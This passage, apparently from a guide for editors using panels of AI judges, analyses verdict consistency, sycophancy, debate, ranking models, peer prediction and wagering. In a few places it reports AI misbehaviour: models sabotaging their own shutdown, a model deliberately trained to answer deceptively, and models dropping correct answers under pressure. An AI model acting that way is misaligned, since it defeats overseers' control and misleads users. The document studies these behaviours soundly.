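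Two runs are more likely to disagree than the flip rate alone would indicate. For a judge with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of *f*, the probability of disagreement is 2*f*(1 − *f*), so at a flip rate of 20 percent, a second run contradicts the first 32 percent of the time.

These figures probably overstate the problem for factual claims. By design, the experiment used pairs of good answers, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so there was often little reason to prefer either. Some verdicts may also have changed because the order of the answers varied at random. Flip rates were below 5 percent on knowledge questions and much higher on coding, writing and reasoning.

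*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfectly coherent agent can contradict itself if a question is ambiguous or if it doesn't care which answer it gives. Ambiguity may explain why models in a well-known case sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a task. The behavior largely disappeared once the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority.

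To exclude both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread of the answers is

*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*

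and *e<sup>H</sup>* is the effective number of positions. It equals 1 if all 20 answers are compatible, 1.22 if one answer contradicts the other 19, and 2 if they split evenly.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions. They held a single position across all 20 answers on 71 to 94 percent of questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions and don't claim that it proves the models coherent. Twenty answers can also miss rare positions. A position that a model takes 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of not appearing.

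Models further trained on narrow, harmful material did much worse, with up to about 2.3 times as many effective positions. One model, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but when users asked "Who am I?" it was just as likely to tell them that they were Hitler. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored coherence in the few models on which Graham and colleagues tried it. Editors who train a judge on a narrow set of medical claims should therefore check that its verdicts are still stable.

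The two experiments suggest that recent models give consistent verdicts on clear questions and less consistent ones on close questions. This is a problem for the editors, because the claims near their acceptance threshold are likely to be close. The wording of the claim matters too. "Interacts badly with grapefruit juice" could mean that the juice measurably changes the drug's level or that it endangers patients, and judges that switch between "true" and "false" may be switching between these two readings.

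For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to rules on voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

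A chatbot can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it repeats the same outdated figure every day. A changed answer can be an improvement if the facts have changed or the company has updated the model. Editors who reuse verdicts should record the date and model version with each one, so they can tell a random change from a change in the model.

### Changing the wording

Repeating a prompt can't show how much the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two sets of instructions with the same meaning on ten questions, with 20 runs for each judge and wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes might have happened without rewording, since 20 runs are too few to establish the majority verdict reliably when a judge is almost evenly split.

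Probability estimates can also change. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 percent chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. In a separate chat, it gave a 10 percent chance to an equivalent outcome, that the death toll would "reach four figures". The example comes from a list of contradictions, so it shows how large such a change can be but not how common it is.

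The order of the options can also change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini 48 science questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, taking 50 samples each time. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on 56 percent of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. If the questions had been asked only in the original order, part of this position bias would have looked like confidence in an answer.

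Stronger models seem less sensitive to rewording that doesn't change the question. Graham and colleagues asked the same 20 short factual questions neutrally, with a promise of reward, and with a threat of punishment, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models again contradicted themselves very little. The questions were clear and had known answers, so the result is less reassuring for disputed claims.

### Objecting to the answer

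*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment from *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London launched in November 2026. The researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions by disagreeing, posing as experts and citing made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. The report doesn't break these results down by model.

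Illingworth then used the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three false climate claims. None of the chatbots gave way at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four times after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is small, but it suggests that some products are more susceptible to pressure than others.

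The UNESCO experiment started from correct answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have had a perfect score. Editors also need judges that abandon wrong answers when someone gives them a good reason. Suppose a judge is right on a share *a* of claims, and an objection makes it abandon a right answer with probability *h* and correct a wrong one with probability *c*. Its accuracy after the objection is

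*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is an improvement only if *c* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *h*. A judge that starts out 80 percent accurate must correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. For a judge that starts out 95 percent accurate, the multiple is more than 19. Routinely asking "Are you sure?" and recording the second answer is therefore riskier with a good judge than with a poor one, unless the good judge is also much better at recognizing when it was right.

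### Stated probabilities and decisions

A judge may also state one probability and act on another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

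Suppose a model gives many patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the rest, its decisions contain information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues therefore require that, among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill. They also require that decisions shift towards those better suited to an ill patient as the stated probability rises. They prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes without assuming what the model wants. (The proof covers a broad class of agents that roughly, though not perfectly, pursue some goal.)

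All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second predictor.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
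| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 combinations, so the stated probabilities usually left out little. Results were better on the second condition, with decisions clearly following the stated probabilities in nine combinations and clearly violating the condition in one, Llama on fever. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes what it says, because a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and act as if the false reports were true.

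*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal et al., 2025) tested whether models bet in the direction their stated beliefs implied. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it found that well-calibrated statements of uncertainty don't necessarily lead to consistent actions. So even if a judge's probabilities are well calibrated, an editor can't assume that its "true" and "false" votes will follow them. The calibration test should use the kind of answer the panel will use.

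*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most favorable evidence for treating models as having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings. The models had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, work out whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and predict the results of social science experiments. They had to answer some questions with a probability and others with a decision.

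Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number *z* between 0 and 1, the inferred belief, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. For yes-or-no decisions, their main equation is

log-odds of "yes" = *α<sub>j</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* × log-odds of *z*

where *α<sub>j</sub>* and *β<sub>j</sub>* depend on the question, and *β<sub>j</sub>* is positive. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second number didn't detectably improve the predictions.

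They also compared three instructions that should lead to the same choice: acting if the probability is above one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. For the strongest models, a single stated probability also had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking a capable judge for a probability is therefore a reasonable way to predict its decision, at least in settings like these.

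Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This bears on whose belief a verdict expresses, because the verdict depends partly on the model's weights, which are the same in every conversation, and partly on reasoning that occurs in only one.

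Editors therefore learn less from five verdicts given after a single piece of reasoning than from five fresh conversations. If half the variation comes from the reasoning, the formula for the effective number of votes gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), so the five verdicts provide about as much information as 1.7 from fresh conversations.

### Steady answers that are wrong

A judge can pass every test of stability and still be wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Ding's analysis of 265,000 samples, in which GPT-4.1 answered the science questions more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 89 percent of GPT-4.1's samples for a question gave its most common answer, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right slightly less often, on 48 percent of questions compared with 52 percent.

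The samples came from 53 people on a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts. On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked them, though a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that the data mix different people's prompts and don't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions, and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

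Newer models showed a similar pattern in a smaller check. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88 percent of 48 science questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent overall, but 20 percent of the answers it repeated that consistently were wrong. This shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more reliable, though 48 questions are too few to establish that Sonnet is the better judge.

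Asking a model the same question repeatedly can fail to correct its errors, even when they are rare. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes tests on the admission exam for American law schools, with five samples per question. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 percent of the 1,037 questions. When they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. A majority vote corrected GPT-5's answer on only 18 questions. Repetition removes random mistakes, but the best models make few of those on such questions.

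Self-agreement is still useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In a simulation on his data, Ding stopped sampling once a clear consensus appeared. This reduced the average from 50 samples to about 20 without raising the error rate, because the remaining samples would seldom have changed the answer.

### Discussion before the vote

In some panels, the judges debate before they vote. Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure. Each judge answers alone, then reads the others' answers and responds again. The debate ends when all the judges agree. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the majority decides.

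To save computation, they also propose stopping the debate when the verdicts stabilize. After each round, an algorithm estimates how the number of correct judges varies across tasks, and stops the debate once this distribution hardly changes between rounds. As described, the method counts correct verdicts, so it needs labelled data. Stable verdicts may still be wrong, because judges can stop changing one another's minds without having found the answer.

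Hu and colleagues report that debate was more accurate than majority voting in their experiments, and they offer a proof that this should be so under certain assumptions. The proof requires at least one judge to start from the right understanding of the question. It also assumes that the judges' answers are independent once their understanding of the question is fixed. After reading the other answers, a judge gives each possible understanding *θ* a weight proportional to

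P(question | *θ*) × P(*θ*) × P(answer 1 | *θ*) × … × P(answer *n* | *θ*)

This is the rule for multiplying independent evidence, so it has the same weakness when judges share mistakes. Suppose a question has two readings that seem equally likely at first. The question favors the right reading by two to one, and each answer favors the reading behind it by three to one. If one judge starts with the right reading and four with the wrong one, the odds of the right reading become 2 × 3 / 3<sup>4</sup>, and its probability is about 7 percent.

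Judges can also herd, adopting an answer because other judges gave it rather than because of the reasons they offered. If judges repeatedly copy the answer of a randomly chosen panel member until all of them agree, the share of right answers stays the same on average at every step. The final answer is therefore right as often as a single judge was at the start. With five independent judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, a majority of first votes would be right 94.2 percent of the time. Random copying would reduce this to 80 percent and make every verdict unanimous.

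If every judge instead sensibly adopts the majority's answer, the final verdict is as accurate as the first vote, but it no longer shows the editors how the judges first split.

| First vote | Share of claims | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |
| After all judges adopt the majority's answer | 100% | 94.2% |

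If the editors require 95 percent certainty, they can print 74 percent of the claims based on the first votes, and 99.1 percent of those would be right. They can't print any based on the votes after discussion, because every claim has the same five-to-zero vote and a 94.2 percent chance of being right. Editors who mistook the unanimous votes for independent ones would print everything, including the claims on which the judges first split three to two.

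Real discussion can do better than copying, since a judge may point out an error that the others recognize. But it can also end in agreement on a wrong answer. In the debates that Wang, Xie and colleagues used to test conformal prediction, about one in seven of the final unanimous answers was wrong.

Discussion is even less likely to correct an error when all the judges rely on the same evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents that shared the same evidence still accepted unsupported claims more than half the time after a majority vote or review by another model. A reviewer who reads the same material can draw the same unjustified conclusion.

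### Recording more than one answer

Editors can estimate how often a judge gives each verdict by asking it several times, in fresh conversations and with several wordings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority verdict of 11 runs matched that of all 50 runs about 95 percent of the time. If each judge in the grapefruit example has an 80 percent chance of answering "true", the claim gets at least four votes 74 percent of the time when each judge answers once, and 99.9 percent of the time when the editors take the majority of 11 answers from each.

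That makes the decision repeatable but hides how much each judge's answers vary. The panel would now vote five to zero 94 percent of the time, although each judge still answers "false" one time in five. The editors should therefore keep the share of "true" answers as well as each judge's majority verdict, and use labelled data to measure how often claims with similar shares are right.

They should also record which judge gave each answer and under which wording. If they put three wordings of a claim to five judges, four times each, and 48 of the 60 answers are "true", very different patterns of answers could have produced that total.

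| Pattern | Likely cause | What the editors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge answers "true" about 80 percent of the time under each wording | The models are uncertain | Check a source, or print the claim with a note |
| Four judges always answer "true" and one always answers "false" | The models disagree | Read the dissenter's reasons and check them against a source |
| All 40 answers are "true" under two wordings, but only 8 of 20 under the third | The wordings differ in meaning, or one is leading | Clarify the claim and ask again |

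Further repetition would not help much with any of these patterns. It would only measure the uncertainty more precisely in the first and confirm an already clear disagreement in the second.

If the judges discuss a claim, the editors should store each judge's first answer before any judge sees another's. They can then use labelled claims to count how often discussion corrects a wrong panel verdict and how often it makes a right one wrong. Only the changed verdicts show whether discussion helps, so even a large test may contain little evidence. If discussion changed 20 verdicts in a test of 200 true-or-false claims, correcting 14 and making 6 wrong, accuracy would rise by four percentage points, but a result at least that favorable would occur about 6 percent of the time even if each change were as likely to do harm as good.

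## Preferences and rewards: methods that assume a model has stable utilities

Some methods treat a judge as an agent with preferences, which requires more of it than a steady verdict. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome, so if the agent prefers *x* to *y*, *x* has the higher utility. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gives two conditions under which such numbers exist. Preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*.

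Panels rely on utilities in two ways. When judges compare answers two at a time, the ranking method assumes that the choices reflect a single scale of quality. It doesn't require the judge to want anything. A system that rewards judges for honest reports relies on the much stronger assumption that a judge prefers a higher reward and chooses its report to get one.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

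Suppose the editors have three drafts of the grapefruit entry, and a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No quality scores fit these choices, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The editors can't use the judge to pick a winner either. If they compare two drafts and then compare the winner with the third, the third draft always wins, so the result depends on which two they compare first.

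A judge that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. Small models can do worse. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had open models compare six candidate replies to each of a set of conversations. When the models judged how engaging the replies were, the average cycle rate was 44 percent. With six replies, the rate can't exceed 40 percent if presentation order makes no difference, so some cycles must have come from judges that changed their choice when the replies swapped places.

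The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into a ranking, gives each answer *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

P(judge prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. The method finds the scores that best fit the judges' choices or stated probabilities. If a judge gives 80 percent to A over B, to B over C and to C over A, the best fit is three equal scores. These predict 50 percent for every pair, so the judge's fairly confident preferences don't show up in the scores.

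Applied to a whole panel, the ordinary model averages the judges' probabilities and so treats all judges as equally reliable. Qian and colleagues' extension, BT-σ, gives each judge *k* a number *σ<sub>k</sub>* and divides the gap between scores by it:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)/*σ<sub>k</sub>*</sup>)

A large *σ<sub>k</sub>* pulls the predictions for that judge towards 50 percent and reduces the judge's influence on the scores. The method estimates the scores and every *σ<sub>k</sub>* together, without labelled data. Suppose the panel's scores for drafts A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. The table shows the *σ<sub>k</sub>* that best fits each of three judges.

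| Judge | A over B | B over C | A over C | Best *σ<sub>k</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and decisive | 80% | 80% | 94% | 0.7 |
| Consistent but cautious | 60% | 60% | 69% | 2.5 |
| Cyclic | 80% | 80% | 20% | Infinite |

The cyclic judge loses all its influence, but the cautious judge also loses some, even though its answers fit the scale perfectly. A high *σ<sub>k</sub>* can therefore mean that a judge is inconsistent or merely that it avoids extreme probabilities.

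In practice, *σ<sub>k</sub>* mostly tracked inconsistency. On 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between 1/*σ<sub>k</sub>* and the share of comparisons free of cycles. The correlation between 1/*σ<sub>k</sub>* and how well a judge's ranking matched people's was 0.72, and both correlations were calculated from only eight judges.

The gain in accuracy was small. The average correlation between the panel's rankings and human rankings was 0.45 when the researchers averaged each summary's chances of winning, 0.49 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 0.505 with BT-σ. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. The main benefit of BT-σ is therefore that the editors don't need to know which judge is best. Like other rules that use no labelled data, it can't correct a bias that most judges share. It also needs the models' internal probabilities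 for each word, which aren't available for most commercial models.

The editors also can't decide from a ranking whether to print anything, because the best of three drafts may still be false. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no particular score separates true drafts from false ones.

### Rewarding a judge for predicting its peers

Editors who want honest verdicts but have no labelled claims could reward judges through peer prediction. Like the surprisingly popular method, it looks at how well judges' answers predict one another. Suppose that half of the claims are true and that two judges are each right 80 percent of the time, independently. Both then believe "true" on 34 percent of claims, both believe "false" on 34 percent, and they disagree on the rest. One version of the method works as follows:

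1. Each judge assesses the claim without seeing the other's verdict.
2. A third model, the scorer, estimates the chance that judge 2 will answer "true". Before seeing any verdicts, it says 50 percent.
3. The scorer sees that judge 1 answered "true" and raises its estimate to 68 percent, because judge 2 agrees with judge 1 on 68 percent of claims.
4. Judge 1 receives the logarithm of the new probability of judge 2's actual answer minus the logarithm of the old one. That is log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if judge 2 answered "true", and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if it answered "false".
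5. The judges swap roles, and the scorer rewards judge 2 in the same way.

If judge 1 believes the claim and answers "true", its expected reward is 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07. If it answers "false" instead, its expected reward is about −0.21. The honest answer has the higher expected reward as long as judge 2 also answers honestly.

This argument depends on what the judges believe. Each must have a verdict of its own before it reports one, and both judges and the scorer must agree on what one judge's verdict implies about the other's. Suppose judge 1 knows the claim is a popular myth and is 90 percent sure that judge 2 will repeat it. Judge 1's expected score is then 0.23 for answering "true" and −0.37 for answering "false", the honest answer. The argument also assumes that judge 1 prefers a higher score and can work out which report will bring one.

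*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves that if everyone has the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no judge can expect to gain by changing its behavior alone, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected reward. The paper also proves an approximate version for judges with different priors, provided that the panel and the group of scorers are large and diverse. The groups can need to be very large. If the two measures of variation in the formula add up to 1, the theorem requires over 600 judges and as many scorers on a true-or-false question to guarantee, with 95 percent probability, that lying gains a judge at most 0.1 per claim. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

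Their experiments used much smaller groups. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had a scorer with only 135 million parameters rate answers by peer prediction, and trained the Llama model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

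Small scorers often distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones better than large scorers did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak scorer can't work out the answer itself and relies more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer makes its predictions less accurate. Direct ratings became worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the judge's size.

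The method did less well at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the best scorer, which had half a billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, peer prediction's correlation fell to −0.16. Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Claims about drug interactions depend heavily on recalled facts, so the editors should test the method on such claims before using it.

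Deceptive answers can also outscore honest ones if enough participants are deceptive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, this happened when at least two were deceptive. A smaller scorer was more resistant to deception, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

### Scoring a whole batch of claims

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a version that needs no scorer. For each pair of judges, it counts their joint answers over a batch of claims. If the two judges in the earlier example assess 50 claims, the expected counts are:

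| | Judge 2: "true" | Judge 2: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: "true" | 17 | 8 |
| Judge 1: "false" | 8 | 17 |

The score is the determinant of this table, 17 × 17 − 8 × 8, or 225. The method does the same for a second set of claims and multiplies the two determinants, which gives 50,625 if the counts are the same. A judge that answers "true" to everything produces a row of zeros in the table, so it scores zero. Rewarding plain agreement would be less safe, because two judges that always answered "true" would get the maximum score.

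However, if judge 1 reverses all its answers, both determinants become −225 and their product is still 50,625, so an honest judge and one that always lies get the same score. Two copies of one model can score even higher than honest independent judges. Since the copies always agree, they can have 25 claims in each of two opposite corners, which gives determinants of 625 and a product of 390,625, even if many of their shared answers are wrong.

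The proof that the method rewards honesty assumes that the claims in a batch are alike, that each judge uses the same strategy on all of them, and that the judges' verdicts are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify the independence assumption by noting that the models process each question separately. Kohli's nine judges also processed each question separately, but they still shared many mistakes.

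In the experiments, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted each judge's answer probabilities in whichever direction raised that judge's score, without changing the model's weights. The method therefore didn't require the models to prefer higher scores. With three judges of about 7 billion parameters, the majority vote was right on 70.7 percent of MMLU questions, compared with 60.0 percent for the best alternative method. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 18.1 to 22.5 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

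The judges also became more alike. On MMLU, their accuracies ranged from 42 to 63 percent at the start and from 68 to 69 percent at the end. As with discussion, the editors should therefore save the original verdicts.

### Wagers as a measure of confidence

A judge can also stake something on its answer. In the system that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, call WALLA, each model gives a probability for each possible answer and a wager. Once the right answer is known, model *i* receives

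*w<sub>i</sub>*(*S<sub>i</sub>* − *B<sub>i</sub>* − *cw<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is its wager, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the score for its prediction, *B<sub>i</sub>* is a benchmark based on the other models' predictions and wagers, and *c* is a constant that penalizes large wagers. The panel's probability is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by their wagers.

Suppose a model's score is 1 minus the square of the probability it gave to the wrong answer. A model that believes a claim is 90 percent likely can expect a score of 0.910 if it reports 90 percent and 0.902 if it exaggerates to 99 percent. The model's report doesn't affect the benchmark, so honesty is best whatever the other models do. The wager with the highest expected payout is the model's expected lead over the benchmark divided by 2*c*. If *c* is 0.5, a model that expects to lead by 0.16 should wager 0.16,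 and one that expects to trail should wager nothing and so have no influence.

This calculation assumes the models care only about their average payout. Luo and colleagues leave each model unchanged and train a small separate network, using payouts on past questions, to set the wager from the model's internal activity, so their method doesn't rely on the model caring about payouts. The combined predictions were about as accurate as those of methods that train one central program on all the models' internal data. Unlike peer prediction, WALLA needs known answers to calculate the payouts, and an overconfident model may wager too much until its network has learned from them.

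The pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, December 2025) had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three models only made predictions. In the other, each started with a million fictional coins, was told to maximize its final balance, and chose how much to bet on each prediction, from 1 to 100,000 coins at even odds.

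| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Two errors in 170 bets would show an error rate below 5 percent if the bets were independent, but they weren't, because all nine runs covered the same 100 questions. Some large bets may also have been right mainly because they came late. The models made 150 predictions per round, so in the first round they could stake an average of at most about 6,700 coins on each. By the fourth round, their winnings had raised this limit to about 29,000. Their accuracy rose from 75 to 87 percent over the same rounds, as they learned which models were weak.

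In the comparison condition, the models answered only "yes" or "no", so the pilot can't show whether stakes reveal more than a stated probability would. The models also weren't clearly more accurate with coins. They were right on 81.5 percent of predictions with coins and 79.1 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.089).

### When a reward needs a motive

The assumption that a model wants a higher score matters much more for some uses of a score than for others.

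| Use of the score | What it requires of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | That training can change its behavior | Training a deceptive Llama model on peer prediction scores |
| Measurement | A reliable link between its score and its accuracy | Treating a large stake as a sign of confidence |
| Incentive in a prompt | A desire for the reward that affects its answers | Telling a judge to maximize its coins |

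Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, whatever the model wanted beforehand. The mathematics of incentives is therefore useful for predicting where training will lead, including the risk that training on peer prediction teaches judges to share mistakes or reverse their answers together.

The large bets in Todasco's pilot were usually right. Editors could use that link between bet size and accuracy even if the models had no motive to win and were only imitating the way gamblers write. But the link also has to hold for the kind of claim the editors handle, and only labelled data can show that it does.

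An offer in a prompt, by contrast, has an effect only if the model responds to it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and fitted a utility to each outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of choices that hadn't been used to fit them.

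The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair of entries came from two prompts, one naming an outcome that the model had ranked high and the other naming one that it had ranked low. AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promises.

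| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, even when the differences in utility were larger. Essays were no better when the prompt offered to save 1,000 lives than when it offered nothing. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. A direct appeal did improve the essays, so there was room for them to get better.

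The experiment didn't include the most advanced models, and it tested writing instead of verdicts. The models may also have treated the promises as fictional. Still, it gives the editors little reason to expect that offering a judge points or coins will make it more honest. Asking the judge to check the claim carefully is more promising, although the editors would have to test that too. In the experiment, appeals for effort made the models write more and use rarer words, and neither change would make a verdict more accurate.

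### The dispute over whether models have utilities

The best evidence for coherent utilities comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. To allow for inconsistent choices, they gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

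Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its choices and the more decisive they were. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, far below the 25 percent expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

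They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent between the two. This is a sensible way to remove position bias from an average, but a coherent average doesn't guarantee a stable answer to any single question.

Other changes to a question can have a much larger effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in which an individual's interest conflicted with the group's. It described the problem in two logically equivalent ways and asked each model about each description 20 times. The models chose the second option 4.3 percent of the time under one description and 68.8 percent under the other. An agent that had a fixed utility for each outcome and understood both descriptions would have made the same choice under both.

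The two results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences are coherent when the questions share one format, while the voting experiment changed the description itself. A model could have a coherent ranking under each description, but the two rankings could differ. If so, the editors can't assume that a utility fitted to one prompt will hold after they reword the instructions.

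Even if a model's preferences are stable, some inconsistency may also come from errors in choosing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, describe models that reliably pick the better option only when it is better by more than a certain margin. They estimated a margin of about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, on a scale where some options differed in value by only 0.08. These are old models, but the same pattern would explain why judges are least consistent on close comparisons.

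*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate preferences from errors. Models played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. A model that takes too much may be selfish or may have failed to think about later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate two sets of numbers together. One set describes how much the model cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The other describes how far ahead it plans, how often it repeats its last move, and how often it chooses at random.

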